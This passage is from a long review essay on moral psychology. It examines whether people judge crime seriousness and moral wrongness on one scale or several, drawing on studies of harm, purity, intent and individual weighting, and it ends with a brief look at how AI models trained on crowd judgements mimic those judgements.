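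Neither Gottfredson nor Collins found intent in their results, but they could easily have missed it with the methods they used. Both relied on correlations between people's ratings, which can't reveal a criterion that affects everyone's ratings equally. Gottfredson also left aggravating and mitigating circumstances out of his descriptions as far as possible, so raters had less information about what the offender meant to do.

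Reprobation shouldn't count as a reason people find crimes serious. Severity was one of the ratings that defined it, so explaining seriousness by strong condemnation is nearly circular. Concern may have a similar problem. Reaction is different, since people may prefer to call the police because an offender is dangerous or a car is too heavy to move.

The type of offence might still affect seriousness independently. In *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness*, 242 adults rated 37 offences from the Israeli Penal Code. Harmfulness had the strongest influence for every type of crime, while the influence of intent and wrongfulness varied by type. Some offences also seemed more serious because of their category rather than their own attributes. People may be judging these crimes partly by association, for example by judging a minor drug offence harshly because it reminds them of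 heroin dealing. But the crimes in a category may also share some property that the researchers didn't measure, such as the fear they cause. Researchers could investigate this by describing the same act to different people under different legal labels and comparing their ratings.

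## Is moral wrongness outside the criminal law one quantity or several?

People condemn many acts that are legal or that the police rarely deal with, such as mocking a grieving friend or treating a sacred object with contempt. Psychologists disagree about whether people judge all such acts by the harm they see in them or by several independent standards. They usually ask participants how morally wrong an act is overall. This overall wrongness includes any harm the act does, whereas "wrongfulness" in the studies of crime meant blame apart from harm.

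### The harm account and its rivals

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray proposed in 2015 that harm is common to all moral condemnation. On their account, people have a mental template of wrongdoing in which an agent harms a victim, and they condemn acts that fit it. The harm only has to be perceived, so someone who believes that blasphemy damages souls can condemn it as harmful even if other people see no victim. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter, restates this account and describes perceptions of harm as intuitive and culturally flexible.

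*The theory of dyadic morality*, which develops the account, proposes that seeing an act as harmful makes it seem immoral, and seeing it as immoral makes it seem harmful. This makes the account harder to test. If people rate a supposedly victimless act as both wrong and harmful, the harm they see may have caused their condemnation or resulted from it.

Pluralists think people also use standards that don't reduce to harm. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* describes how, in 1997, Richard Shweder and colleagues used anthropological fieldwork to distinguish the moral themes of autonomy (rights and harm), community (duty and hierarchy) and divinity (sanctity and purity). Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, is now the best-known pluralist theory. Its standard form has five foundations, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority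 and purity. According to this theory, people can condemn someone for privately calling the boss an idiot because it is disrespectful, even if the boss never finds out.

### One scale, several inputs

The best evidence that people judge wrongness on a single scale comes from how quickly they compare violations. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude*, Powell and Horne (2017) first established the relative severity of 20 violations, then had a second group choose the more severe violation in each of the 190 possible pairs.

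The response times followed two patterns that also appear when people compare sizes or numbers. One is the distance effect: people decide faster when two items are further apart, so they pick the larger of 9 and 2 faster than the larger of 9 and 8. The other is the semantic congruity effect: people answer faster when the question suits the items, so with two large animals, they pick the larger one faster than they pick the smaller one. Powell and Horne concluded that people represent moral severity in much the same way as other continuous quantities.

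A single scale can still have several inputs. Suppose a person judges severity as

S = 0.5H + 0.3I + 0.2P

where *H*, *I* and *P* are the harm, injustice and impurity the person sees in an act. A cruel insult with scores of 6, 4 and 0 has a severity of 4.2, and defacing a grave with scores of 2, 2 and 8 has a severity of 3.2. To compare them, the person needs only these two totals, so the response times could show a distance effect even though the insult is bad mainly because of harm and the defacement mainly because of impurity.

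Alternatively, people might never calculate a total. They might instead compare two acts on each criterion and pick the one that is worse on most of them. The scores below show how this could produce contradictions.

| Act | Harm | Injustice | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a person calls one act worse than another when it is worse on at least two of three dimensions, harm, injustice and impurity. B is worse than A on injustice and impurity, C is worse than B on harm and impurity, and A is worse than C on harm and injustice. The person would therefore call B worse than A, C worse than B, and A worse than C. No single scale can represent those choices. If people instead calculate a total, such cycles should come only from careless or changing answers. Response times offer another test. If people find it hard to weigh harm against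 impurity, they should take longer to compare a harmful act with an impure one than to compare two harmful acts that are equally far apart in severity.

So Powell and Horne's result is good evidence that people compare violations on something like a common scale, but we can learn little from it about how many properties determine where a violation falls on that scale.

### Does a larger dose make an act worse?

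One way to look for separate inputs is to increase the amount of wrongdoing and see how much more people condemn it. *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, by Rottman and Young (2019), did this in three studies with 426 American adults. They wrote a milder and a stronger version of each violation and used the same quantities for harm and purity. For example, they matched killing two or 50 deer with drawing graffiti on two or 50 churches. They also matched drawing a drop or a teaspoon of a colleague's blood with pouring the same amounts of sterile urine into a colleague's drink.

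Rottman and Young compared three hypotheses. If people judge all wrongs in the same way, dosage should matter equally for harm and purity. Earlier research had found that intent matters less for purity violations. If people compensate by giving outcomes more weight, dosage should matter more for purity. Rottman and Young favoured the third hypothesis, that people treat impurity like contamination, so even a trace is nearly as bad as a large amount.

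The table shows how much higher people rated the stronger versions, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100.

| Study | Participants | Increase for harm violations | Increase for purity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

Dosage mattered less for purity than for harm in every study, which counts against the first two hypotheses. But it still had some effect on purity, and Rottman and Young acknowledge that harm and purity may differ only in degree.

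The harm account could explain part of this result. A larger rock hurts a farm animal more than a small one does, but eating a larger piece of a corpse doesn't obviously hurt anyone more than eating a small piece. If people judge both acts by harm, dosage should matter more for the rock. This explanation doesn't work for every item, since graffiti on 50 churches clearly does more damage than graffiti on two. A researcher could test it by checking whether the stronger purity violations also seemed more harmful. Participants in the second and third studies rated harmfulness as well as wrongness, and the data are public, but the published analysis averages each violation's harmfulness ratings across its two versions.

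It is also uncertain how far the result applies to other violations. The statistical model allowed some violations to be worse than others overall, but it didn't allow dosage to matter more for some than for others within the same category, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The third study is some evidence that the result applies more widely, because it found a similar difference with 16 new violations. The role of impurity itself is less clear. In the second study, dosage mattered less for violations that people considered more impure, with a correlation of −.69, but in the third study the correlation was only −.12.

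### Is purity a single category?

These comparisons assume that purity violations have something in common. Researchers have used the label for incest, cannibalism, eating rotten food and desecrating holy books, but several findings suggest people don't treat these as one kind of wrong.

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, scanned the brains of 39 adults as they read about 48 violations. Half were physical or psychological harms. The other half were purity violations, involving either incest or exposure to pathogens, such as by drinking human blood. For each small region of the brain, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of activity were for every pair of scenarios, then tested whether scenarios of the same kind produced more similar patterns. Like multidimensional scaling, this method starts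 from similarities between pairs.

Harm and purity violations produced similar patterns in a network of brain regions involved in thinking about other people's minds. The patterns for physical and psychological harms resembled one another most clearly in the precuneus, near the back of the brain. The patterns for purity violations resembled one another in a wider set of regions, including the left inferior frontal gyrus, but those for incest and pathogen violations were largely separate.

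The brain patterns could differ because of who was in the story or what it was about, so they don't show that people used different moral standards. The harm scenarios had an offender and a victim, the incest scenarios had two willing partners, and the pathogen scenarios had one person acting alone. The researchers also sorted the scenarios into kinds beforehand, and they acknowledge that they couldn't show how the brain would group violations naturally.

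The ratings are easier to interpret. Participants in the scanner read each scenario as either an accident or an intentional act and rated its wrongness from 1 to 4. Other people rated the harm without being told whether the act was intentional.

| Type of violation | Harm to others | Harm to oneself | Wrongness if accidental | Wrongness if intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 6.29 | 4.22 | 1.70 | 3.67 |
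| Psychological harm | 4.89 | 3.99 | 1.71 | 3.17 |
| Incest | 4.51 | 5.47 | 1.93 | 3.50 |
| Pathogen | 2.83 | 5.71 | 1.47 | 2.39 |

Intent raised the wrongness of incest by 1.57 points, slightly more than it did for psychological harm (1.46), but raised the wrongness of pathogen violations by only 0.92. On average, then, intent mattered less for purity violations, as is usually claimed, but mainly because of the pathogen violations. People also thought both kinds of purity violation did considerable harm to the person committing them, so under the harm account that person could count as the victim.

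Wasserman and colleagues then had a computer group the scenarios using these and other ratings. With two groups, it separated harm from purity with one mistake. With three, it put nearly all the pathogen violations, such as drinking blood, in their own group, but put the incest violations with eight of the 24 harms. On these ratings, incest was about as similar to some harms as to pathogen violations.

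*Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* (Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues, 2022) concludes that purity is not such a domain. In four studies of American internet users, the largest with 1,312 participants, the researchers took purity violations from earlier research and separated threats to physical health, such as eating putrid food, from offences like selling one's soul. They suspected that people call anything they strongly disapprove of "disgusting", so to test the common claim that purity violations all cause disgust, they also asked how "grossed-out" participants felt. Participants rated the violations unrelated to health as more disgusting than the health-related ones but felt less grossed-out by them. They also rated harming others, which is supposed to belong to a different moral domain, as more disgusting than the purity violations and more likely to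 taint the offender's soul.

Participants also considered most of the purity violations only slightly immoral, if immoral at all. Kollareth and colleagues argue that earlier studies could have missed this because their scales started at "not immoral". On such a scale, random errors can only raise the ratings of an act that nobody condemns, so its average can end up above zero. Their own scale ran from moral to immoral, with a marked neutral point.

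The choice of violations probably matters too. In their first study, Kollareth and colleagues left out highly unusual acts and acts that mixed a health threat with another offence, and their characters lived alone. Rottman and Young's list included incest and cannibalism, which people condemned about as strongly as the matched harms. Kollareth and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that impurity alone often attracts little condemnation, but it doesn't explain why people condemn incest.

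Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, studied what people infer about an offender. In their first study, 372 participants answered questions such as how likely someone who pushes ahead in a queue would be to drive past an injured man. The acts covered the five foundations, a proposed sixth called liberty (which concerns oppressive or overbearing conduct), rudeness, and ordinary behaviour such as parasailing. Average wrongness was almost the same for all six foundations, so people couldn't simply infer that someone who had done something very bad would do other very bad things.

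Participants saw violations of care, fairness, loyalty and authority as closely related to one another and to rudeness, a group Landy and Bartels call "propriety". They saw violations of purity and liberty as distinct from this group and from each other. Multidimensional scaling produced a similar grouping, with a stress of .08 in two dimensions and .04 in three, although low stress is expected with only eight categories.

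Purity violations again did not form a very coherent category. On average, participants thought someone who had committed one purity violation had a 36 per cent chance of committing another, compared with 60 to 68 per cent for the other foundations. This is partly because purity violations are rare, and a person with one strange habit probably doesn't have a second.

In a later study, Landy and Bartels accounted for how rare each violation is by measuring how much learning about one violation raised the estimated likelihood of another. The increase averaged 13.3 percentage points when both violations belonged to the same one of their groups, and 3.6 points when they belonged to different groups. When they instead grouped care, fairness and liberty together, and loyalty, authority and purity together, as moral foundations theorists do, the increases were 11.6 and 5.3 points. Both groupings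 help predict which violations people expect to go together, but Landy and Bartels's does so better. They think their findings are probably not a problem for moral foundations theory, which is about what people value rather than what they expect offenders to do next.

Like Gottfredson's groups of crimes, propriety, purity and liberty are types of wrongdoing. They don't explain why one act is worse than another.

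### Is harm enough?

In Rottman and Young's studies, something besides harm seems to have contributed to how wrong participants judged purity violations to be. In the second study, participants judged the harm and purity violations about equally wrong, but gave the harm violations an average of 68 out of 100 for harmfulness and the purity violations 55. In the third study the averages were 58 and 43. If wrongness depended only on harm, equally wrong acts should seem equally harmful. The purity violations still scored well above zero for harm, as Schein and Gray would expect.

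*Representations of moral violations* (Landy, 2016) provides similar evidence. Landy used violations that earlier participants had rated as about equally wrong. In his third study, purity violations scored highest for wrongness, at 5.68 out of 9, but second lowest for intrinsic harm, at 4.93. Care violations scored 5.25 for wrongness and 5.77 for harm. The differences are small, but if wrongness depended only on harm, care violations should have scored higher than purity violations for wrongness.

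Other results in the same paper fit the harm account better. Landy's studies supported his prediction that conservatives, who tend to value authority, loyalty and purity more than liberals do, would see violations of these values as both more harmful and more wrong. Disagreements about wrongness therefore tend to accompany disagreements about harm. But the correlation can't show that the perceived harm came first, since causation may run both ways.

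The answer also depends on what "harm" means. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, argue that earlier research failed to distinguish harm from injustice. A dentist can cause pain without treating the patient unjustly, and someone can cheat a stranger who never notices or suffers. In four studies, they measured harm, meaning pain or suffering, separately from injustice. Piazza, in *What makes people think action morally wrong*, reports that injustice was the most important consideration but not the only one.

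He thinks this supports pluralism, but not the version in moral foundations theory, because some of the five foundations added little or nothing once the others were taken into account. He also points out that people can see one act as harmful, unjust and disrespectful to authority at the same time, and that each of these perceptions can contribute to one overall judgement, as in the formula above.

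Others doubt that any such formula exists. Royzman and Borislow (2022) argued that whatever condition theorists propose for a harmful act to be wrong, there are harmful acts that meet it but that people don't consider immoral. Kurthy and Sousa replied in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* that Royzman and Borislow hadn't tested the most important condition, injustice. They repeated the earlier design with a measure of perceived injustice, varied injustice in a second study, and concluded that seeing an act as unjust leads people to judge it wrong. Royzman and Borislow (2023) responded that people sometimes call an act unjust without calling it wrong.

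Such cases would show that injustice isn't always sufficient for wrongness, but it could still be one of several inputs. A small injustice might add too little to make an act wrong, or a good reason for the act might outweigh it.

Schein and Gray could also count unjust treatment as a harm to the victim, even when it causes no suffering. Their account would then fit Piazza and colleagues' findings, but the two sides would differ mainly over what to call harm. To keep the dispute testable, harm theorists need to say in advance which acts they expect people to see as harmful. Researchers could then vary suffering and injustice separately in the same story and see which changes how wrong people think the act is.

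## Do people who agree on seriousness rely on the same dimensions?

People who agree on seriousness don't necessarily rely on the same dimensions. The most harmful crimes are usually also the ones people consider most wrong, so two people can weight harm and wrongfulness very differently and still rank familiar crimes in the same order. Researchers have offered three accounts of this agreement: everyone shares a single scale of seriousness, everyone shares several dimensions but weights them differently, or some people use dimensions that others don't. The evidence for the single scale comes from surveys about crime, but most of the evidence for the other two accounts comes from judgements about other things.

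### How different standards produce the same order

Suppose that Clara and David agree on how harmful and how wrong each of six offences is, and that both judge seriousness as

S = *w*H + (1 − *w*)W

where *H* is harm, *W* is wrongfulness and *w* is the weight on harm. Clara's weight on harm is 0.8 and David's is 0.2.

| Offence | Harm | Wrongfulness | Clara's score | David's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
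| Murder | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Armed robbery | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Burglary | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shoplifting | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Negligent pollution | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Failed poisoning | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

If a survey covered only murder, robbery, burglary and shoplifting, Clara and David would rank the offences the same way, and their scores would correlate at .99. Their standards conflict only over the pollution and the failed poisoning. Clara thinks the pollution is almost as bad as the armed robbery and the poisoning about half as bad as the burglary. David thinks the poisoning is almost as bad as the robbery and the pollution is milder than the burglary. Across all six offences, their scores correlate at .65.

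If one offence is both more harmful and more wrongful than another, anyone who judges by this formula will rank it higher, whatever their weights. A researcher can therefore learn about a person's weights from a pair of offences only if one is more harmful and the other more wrongful. If the gap in harm is *a* points and the gap in wrongfulness is *b* points, a person will rank the more harmful offence as more serious if their weight on harm is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). For the pollution and the poisoning, that threshold is 6/13, or about .46. A researcher could work out from the rankings of all six offences that Clara's weight on harm is between .50 and .83 and David's is between .14 and .40. Their rankings of the four familiar crimes are compatible with any weight from 0 to 1.

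Real surveys are much more like the list of four. In Akdeniz's Turkish data, average harm and average wrongfulness correlated at about .9. If harm and wrongfulness vary equally from crime to crime and correlate at ρ, the scores of two people with Clara's and David's weights will correlate at

r = (0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

which is .96 when ρ is .9. Researchers would have great difficulty telling that apart from complete agreement.

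So disagreement isn't good evidence of different weights either. Two Baltimore residents' ratings correlated at only about .31. If harm and wrongfulness were as closely linked on the Baltimore list as on the Turkish one, even weights as different as Clara's and David's could explain very little of that disagreement. Most of it would have to come from things like careless answers, other criteria, or different opinions about how harmful or wrong a particular crime is.

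A researcher can easily mistake those different opinions for different weights. Elena weights harm and wrongfulness equally, but she blames negligent polluters more than Clara does, so she gives the pollution 6 for wrongfulness instead of 3. Her seriousness score is 7.0, the same as Clara's. Warr's respondents who thought all crimes equally wrong would likewise seem to give wrongfulness no weight, however much they cared about it. To tell weights from opinions, a researcher has to ask each person how harmful and how wrong the offences are, as Warr did.

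### When intention and outcome conflict

Psychologists often write stories that separately vary whether someone means to do harm and whether any harm results, so that they can compare accidents and failed attempts with intentional harm and harmless acts. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* used such stories with adolescents living in institutions and a comparison group. The adolescents in institutions judged accidental harm less permissible than the comparison group did, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in their judgments of harmless acts. The adolescents in institutions may have either given more weight to the outcome or suspected that the people in the stories had been careless.

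The weight a person gives each dimension can also change with the question. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* cites Cushman's earlier finding that people consider both intention and outcome when deciding on punishment but rely mainly on intention when deciding how wrong an act is. So the same person could answer like Clara when asked about punishment and like David when asked about wrongness.

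The weights may also depend on the act and the point of view. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) found that people based blame more on intention when they took another person's perspective and more on outcome when they took their own. Intention also predicted blame more strongly when the outcome was minor. Similarly, Kluin and colleagues found that intent made less difference to how people judged environmental crimes that did considerable harm. If this holds for crimes generally, *w* isn't a constant, and a weight estimated from petty offences may not apply to serious ones.

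### Does everyone share one scale?

The best evidence for a single shared scale comes from postal surveys in the German cities of Mannheim (2016), Heidelberg (2017) and Pforzheim (2019). In each city, between 2,230 and 3,272 residents rated 13 or 14 offences from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (very bad). Researchers analysed the ratings with an unfolding model called SOCID, which places residents and crimes on one map and treats each rating as the distance between a resident and a crime.

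On the Pforzheim map, the crimes lay almost in a straight line, from smoking cannabis at one end to indecent touching at the other. The lines for the other two cities were very similar. The two-dimensional Pforzheim map had a stress of .105, compared with .156 for the best of 500 maps based on shuffled ratings. A third dimension lowered the stress only to .090, and a fourth to .082. The researchers concluded that everyone shares a common scale of seriousness and that people differ in where they stand in relation to it.

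Older people and people who valued tradition, conformity and security tended to be farther from the line (both correlations were about .29). Gender made almost no difference.

For example, three crimes might lie on a vertical line at heights 0, 3 and 6, with each resident's rating of a crime equal to their distance from it. A resident one unit to the side of the lowest crime rates them 1.0, 3.2 and 6.1. A resident six units to the side of the middle crime rates them 6.7, 6.0 and 6.7. This more distant resident takes all three crimes seriously, as older people in Pforzheim tended to do, but considers the middle one the least serious. People can therefore rank the crimes differently even though the crimes lie on the same line for everyone, so the map is weaker evidence of agreement than the phrase "common scale" suggests.

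The map also can't show why residents judged the crimes as they did. The researchers interpret the line as wrongfulness, harmful consequences or both, but they couldn't separate the two. The same map would fit both Clara's and David's ratings if they rated only murder, robbery, burglary and shoplifting.

The ratings were also heavily clustered at the top of the scale. The researchers left out murder, rape and arson because they expected the answers to vary too little. Even so, 16 per cent of respondents gave every offence the same rating, nearly always a 7. The average rating in Pforzheim was 6.17 among people under 40 and 6.65 among those aged 60 or over.

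When the researchers mapped these age groups separately, the older group's map fitted better (stress of .086 against .127) but was less trustworthy. Cocaine use fell to the bottom of the scale, and the researchers could have moved it a long way without making the fit much worse. The map is close to the degenerate solution in which all the crimes lie on a circle around the raters. The ceiling probably made the main map look better too, because even the shuffled ratings fitted fairly well, with an average stress of .161.

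Some offences fitted the common scale much less well than others. Fare evasion accounted for 19 per cent of the misfit, tax fraud for 14 per cent and robbery for only 3 per cent. If every offence had fitted equally well, each would have accounted for about 7 per cent. The researchers suggest that people were unsure about fare evasion or found it hard to compare with the other offences. Some residents may also have judged fare dodgers by the tiny loss they cause and others by their dishonesty, which is how Clara and David would disagree. One group of people fitted the scale badly because they took property crimes much less seriously than other crimes.

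Finally, people filling in an anonymous survey have little reason to think hard. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes the values a person holds from those they bring to mind when making a particular judgement. It draws on Tetlock's finding that people think in more complex ways when the situation demands it, such as when they will have to account for their decision. The SOCID researchers suspect that respondents may have relied on a simplified, stereotyped order of crimes. The single scale may therefore describe how people answer quick surveys better than how they would judge a case as jurors.

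### Shared dimensions with personal weights

In INDSCAL, everyone uses the same dimensions but gives them different weights. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette doubts that moral judgements work like this. She argues that when researchers ask how similar two cases are morally, one person may compare their catastrophic consequences and another their fairness, so averaging their answers makes little sense.

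In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (2020), Verheyen and Peterson tested this objection on 475 students taking an engineering ethics course in Texas, of whom they kept 392. The students read ten cases, two chosen to illustrate each of five principles: cost-benefit analysis, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. The cases included the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, internet censorship in China and a town's dispute over fracking. The students rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of cases and chose the principle that should apply to each case. About half rated the similarities before seeing the list of principles.

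The two cases for each principle lay close together on the averaged maps. Autonomy and fairness separated only in three dimensions, where the map's stress was .088, compared with an average of .140 for random data. Students who hadn't yet seen the principles produced much the same map as those who had, so the list of principles didn't create the pattern.

Verheyen and Peterson also stress that the averaged similarity ratings were highly reliable, at .99. But any two students' ratings correlated at only .29 in one version of the survey and .23 in the other. By the formula used for the Baltimore averages, averaging ratings within groups of 173 and 219 people who agree this loosely gives a reliability of about .99. The averages would be just as reliable if the students had disagreed because they used different standards, so the high reliability doesn't settle Shrader-Frechette's objection.

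The INDSCAL analysis is more relevant because it gives each student separate weights. Weights near zero would have meant that a student's judgements bore little relation to the common map, and no student had them. In three dimensions, the lowest weights in one version of the survey were .76, .93 and 1.25. Verheyen and Peterson are therefore probably right that the students had something in common.

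The students' judgments may have had fairly little in common. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one of the two cases for each principle, which they could do in 32 ways, most of the resulting maps fitted no better than maps of shuffled data. The pattern came mainly from students seeing that the two cases for each principle were alike, such as the two sustainability cases. This is good evidence that people recognise similar moral problems, but much weaker evidence that they compare all ten cases along the same few dimensions.

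The students also disagreed about which principle applied to each case, and only 9 per cent assigned all ten cases to the principles the researchers had intended. Students who departed more often from the intended principles tended to fit the common map worse, with correlations between .26 and .35. This could mean that students who apply different principles also see different similarities, as Shrader-Frechette would expect. But carelessness could also explain the correlations, because careless students would have done badly on both tasks and the three attention checks may not have caught them all.

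The students didn't rate how wrongly anyone had acted, so the study can't show whether people who agree about wrongness give the dimensions similar weights. At most, it can show that a common map describes how students compare moral problems.

### Do some people use different dimensions?

Forsyth and Pope concluded that people who agree on seriousness do rely on the same dimensions, after finding that no single map fitted all 24 students' comparisons of 15 psychology experiments. They had chosen the students for their scores on idealism, the belief that good results are always possible without harming anyone, and relativism, the doubt that universal moral rules are much use. Situationists score high on both. Absolutists are idealists who believe in universal rules, subjectivists are relativists who accept that some harm is unavoidable, and exceptionists believe in rules but allow exceptions.

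The table lists Forsyth and Pope's names for the main dimensions behind each group's judgements of how unethical the experiments were. The last column shows how much of the variation in these judgements the dimensions explained.

| Group | Number of students | Dimensions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situationists | 6 | Costs against benefits, upset to subjects | 83.1% |
| Absolutists | 5 | Potential costs, psychological harm, risky procedures | 78.5% |
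| Subjectivists | 6 | Harm to subjects, scientific legitimacy, invasiveness | 67.9% |
| Exceptionists | 7 | Consequences, scientific legitimacy, size of costs, deception | 81.8% |

With only 15 experiments, three dimensions unrelated to the ethical judgements would explain about 21 per cent of the variation by chance, and four would explain about 29 per cent. The actual figures are far higher, so the dimensions were strongly related to what the students condemned.

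But the groups' dimensions differed less than their names suggest. Ignoring the signs, which are arbitrary, the subjectivists' "harm to subjects" dimension correlated at .73 with a harm dimension among situationists, .70 with "potential costs" among absolutists, and .76 with "scientific legitimacy" among exceptionists. So subjectivists and exceptionists arranged the experiments similarly on these dimensions, even though Forsyth and Pope gave them quite different names.

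The small groups are another reason for doubt. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students from their survey, 30 to 50 per cent of the resulting maps failed at least one test of whether they reflected real structure. Forsyth and Pope based each map on at most seven students. The two studies used different cases and methods, but maps based on so few people could easily differ by chance.

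The groups may also have agreed about most of the experiments. Absolutists were harsher than everyone else about five of the 15, including the Stanford prison simulation, in which students played prisoners and guards. Situationists considered the simulation ethical because they thought its benefits outweighed its harms. People with different standards should disagree about a case like this, and Forsyth and Pope plausibly found a real difference in emphasis, but they didn't show that the four groups had no dimensions in common.

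### Fifteen dimensions for each person

A much larger study, *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, estimates separate weights for each person. Over and Greenberg had 359 Americans each rate the immorality of about 130 scenarios from a pool of 323. The study is best treated as exploratory, because ClearerThinking, the organisation they work with, published it on its own website rather than in a journal and used it to promote a new tool. ClearerThinking makes free self-assessment tools.

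Over and Greenberg began with 38 moral principles, including dishonesty, illegality and disrespect for authority. Two AI language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored how far each scenario violated each principle, and a person decided the score whenever the two differed more than slightly. The researchers told the models to ignore any wrongness unrelated to the principle being scored. For example, poisoning a neighbour's pet out of spite should score 0 for abuse of power.

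The researchers then fitted a separate equation to each participant's ratings. They dropped principles that were vague, were rarely useful or added little to the predictions, which left 15 dimensions. The median participant's equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in that person's ratings. More than half of the participants had eight or fewer dimensions with a weight above zero, and nobody had more than 13. Over and Greenberg conclude that people often rely on fundamentally different principles.

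The zero weights don't show this, because when two principles usually occur together, an equation may give all the weight to one of them. Over and Greenberg dropped physical pain because it rarely improved the predictions once they had included the other principles, but their participants surely still thought hurting people was wrong. They warn that a zero may only mean that related dimensions already cover what someone cares about.

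Counting the positive weights is unreliable too. At the start of the fitting, a dimension that makes no difference to someone has roughly an even chance of getting a positive weight. A dimension with a small real effect may get a negative weight, and the procedure then removes it. A person with eight positive weights might therefore rely on more or fewer than eight dimensions.

The best evidence that people really do weigh the dimensions differently comes from scenarios that divide them. In one, a dog dies in a road accident and its owner cooks and eats it. On a scale from 0 to 5, the 45 raters with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos gave this an average of 4.2, while the 15 with zero weights on both gave it 1.5. If the researchers used these same ratings to estimate the weights, the comparison is partly circular, but one rating among about 130 shouldn't matter much. More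 conservative participants also tended to put more weight on Christian teaching (correlation .39) and less on prejudice (−.31), which would be unlikely if the weights were only noise.

But these may be differences of perception, like the one between Clara and Elena. Every participant's equation used the same scores for the scenarios, so if conservatives and progressives disagree about how prejudiced an act is, that will appear in the equations as a difference in how much they care about prejudice. The study can show that people respond differently to certain kinds of act, and can often predict how, but not whether they have different standards or see different things in the act.

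### Emphasis, reversal and special cases

People can differ in ways that none of these models fully allows. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, sets out three possibilities, which a simplified equation can show. Person *i*'s rating of item *j* is

r<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + Σ w<sub>is</sub>x<sub>js</sub> + u<sub>ij</sub>

where *a* is the person's general leniency or severity, *x* is the item's position on dimension *s*, *w* is the person's weight on that dimension, and *u* is a reaction to that item alone.

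People may differ only in emphasis, so that everyone's weights have the same sign but different sizes, as Clara's and David's do. They may also differ in direction, so that one person counts a quality against an item and another counts it in the item's favour. Or they may have special reactions to particular items. Someone whose brother died of an overdose might condemn heroin dealing far more than their views on harm and wrongfulness would predict.

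Higashi tested these possibilities on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The datasets covered faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, and none concerned crime or morality. He fitted a series of models, each allowing one more kind of difference between people, and checked how well each predicted the judgements of people it hadn't been trained on. A model used some of a new person's judgements, often just 10 to 20, to estimate what that person was like, then predicted the rest.

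For faces, letting a model weight the dimensions differently for each person improved its predictions, but letting the weights change direction added little. In one task, people arranged faces by how similar their personalities seemed. Predictions correlated with the real arrangements at .295 for a model based on the average person, .338 when each person had their own weights, and .341 when those weights could also change direction. Direction mattered more for artworks, where the corresponding figures, using 100 ratings from each person, were .432, .554 and .575. Most raters preferred figurative to abstract art, but 28 per cent fell on the other side of the main dimension of disagreement. Preferences spread continuously from one side to the other, so these raters weren't a separate group.

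This result depended heavily on who was rating. Among 129 students in Japan and China who judged some of the same artworks, allowing weights to change direction improved predictions by only .007, a third of the improvement in the original sample. People with reversed preferences in art were also no more likely than others to have reversed preferences in fashion or landscapes. Higashi reanalysed existing data without registering his predictions in advance, and he worked out the four levels of his model after analysing the first dataset. His results are more useful for showing how to compare the possibilities than for predicting which one fits crime.

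Over and Greenberg didn't allow negative weights, which ruled out reversals, where the same feature makes an act seem worse to one person and better to another. They reason that only a cartoon villain would think an act better because it causes more suffering. That seems right for harm, but less obvious for some of their other dimensions. For example, some people might think better of a protester for defying the authorities, and others worse. Their rule would give someone who admired defiance a weight of zero on authority, the same as someone who didn't care about it.

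Higashi's comparison could be applied to crime fairly easily. Each person would rate the harm, wrongfulness and seriousness of a list of cases, including accidents, failed attempts and others in which harm and wrongfulness conflict. Researchers would use some of the seriousness ratings to estimate how much weight harm and wrongfulness get, then predict the rest, first with the same weights for everyone and then with separate weights for each person. If personal weights didn't improve the predictions, there would be little reason to think that people who agree about murder and burglary agree for different reasons. Repeating the survey a few weeks later would show whether each person's weights were stable.

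People can also disagree about how severe a punishment is, so researchers couldn't avoid the problem by asking them to recommend sentences instead of rating seriousness. In *Factor analysis applied to magnitude estimates of punishment Seriousness*, McClelland and Alpert (1985) had 152 recently arrested people rate the severity of various punishments. Their ratings differed mainly for long prison terms, milder penalties such as probation or short jail terms, and fines. Someone who recommends a fine for negligent pollution may therefore think that the offence is minor or that a fine is a heavy punishment.

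## Do crowd judgements of wrongness carry over to AI systems trained on them?

AI models trained on crowd judgements usually match the crowd on new cases that resemble the ones they learned from. There is much weaker evidence that they match the crowd on unfamiliar cases, match other groups of people, or respond to the same properties of an act as the crowd does.

To make the training data, developers collect a large number of described situations, each paired with a person's judgement of it. The model assigns a probability to every possible judgement of a situation, and training adjusts the model to reduce

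loss = −Σ log p(judgement | situation)

where the sum runs over all the pairs. If 70 out of 100 people call an act wrong, the loss on those 100 labels is lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of .7. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to one project of this kind, argues that the most one can expect from such a model is to mimic the people who supplied the labels.

In preference learning, people choose between two options instead. The model gives each option a score *U*, and the probability that people choose A over B is

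P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(U<sub>A</sub> − U<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

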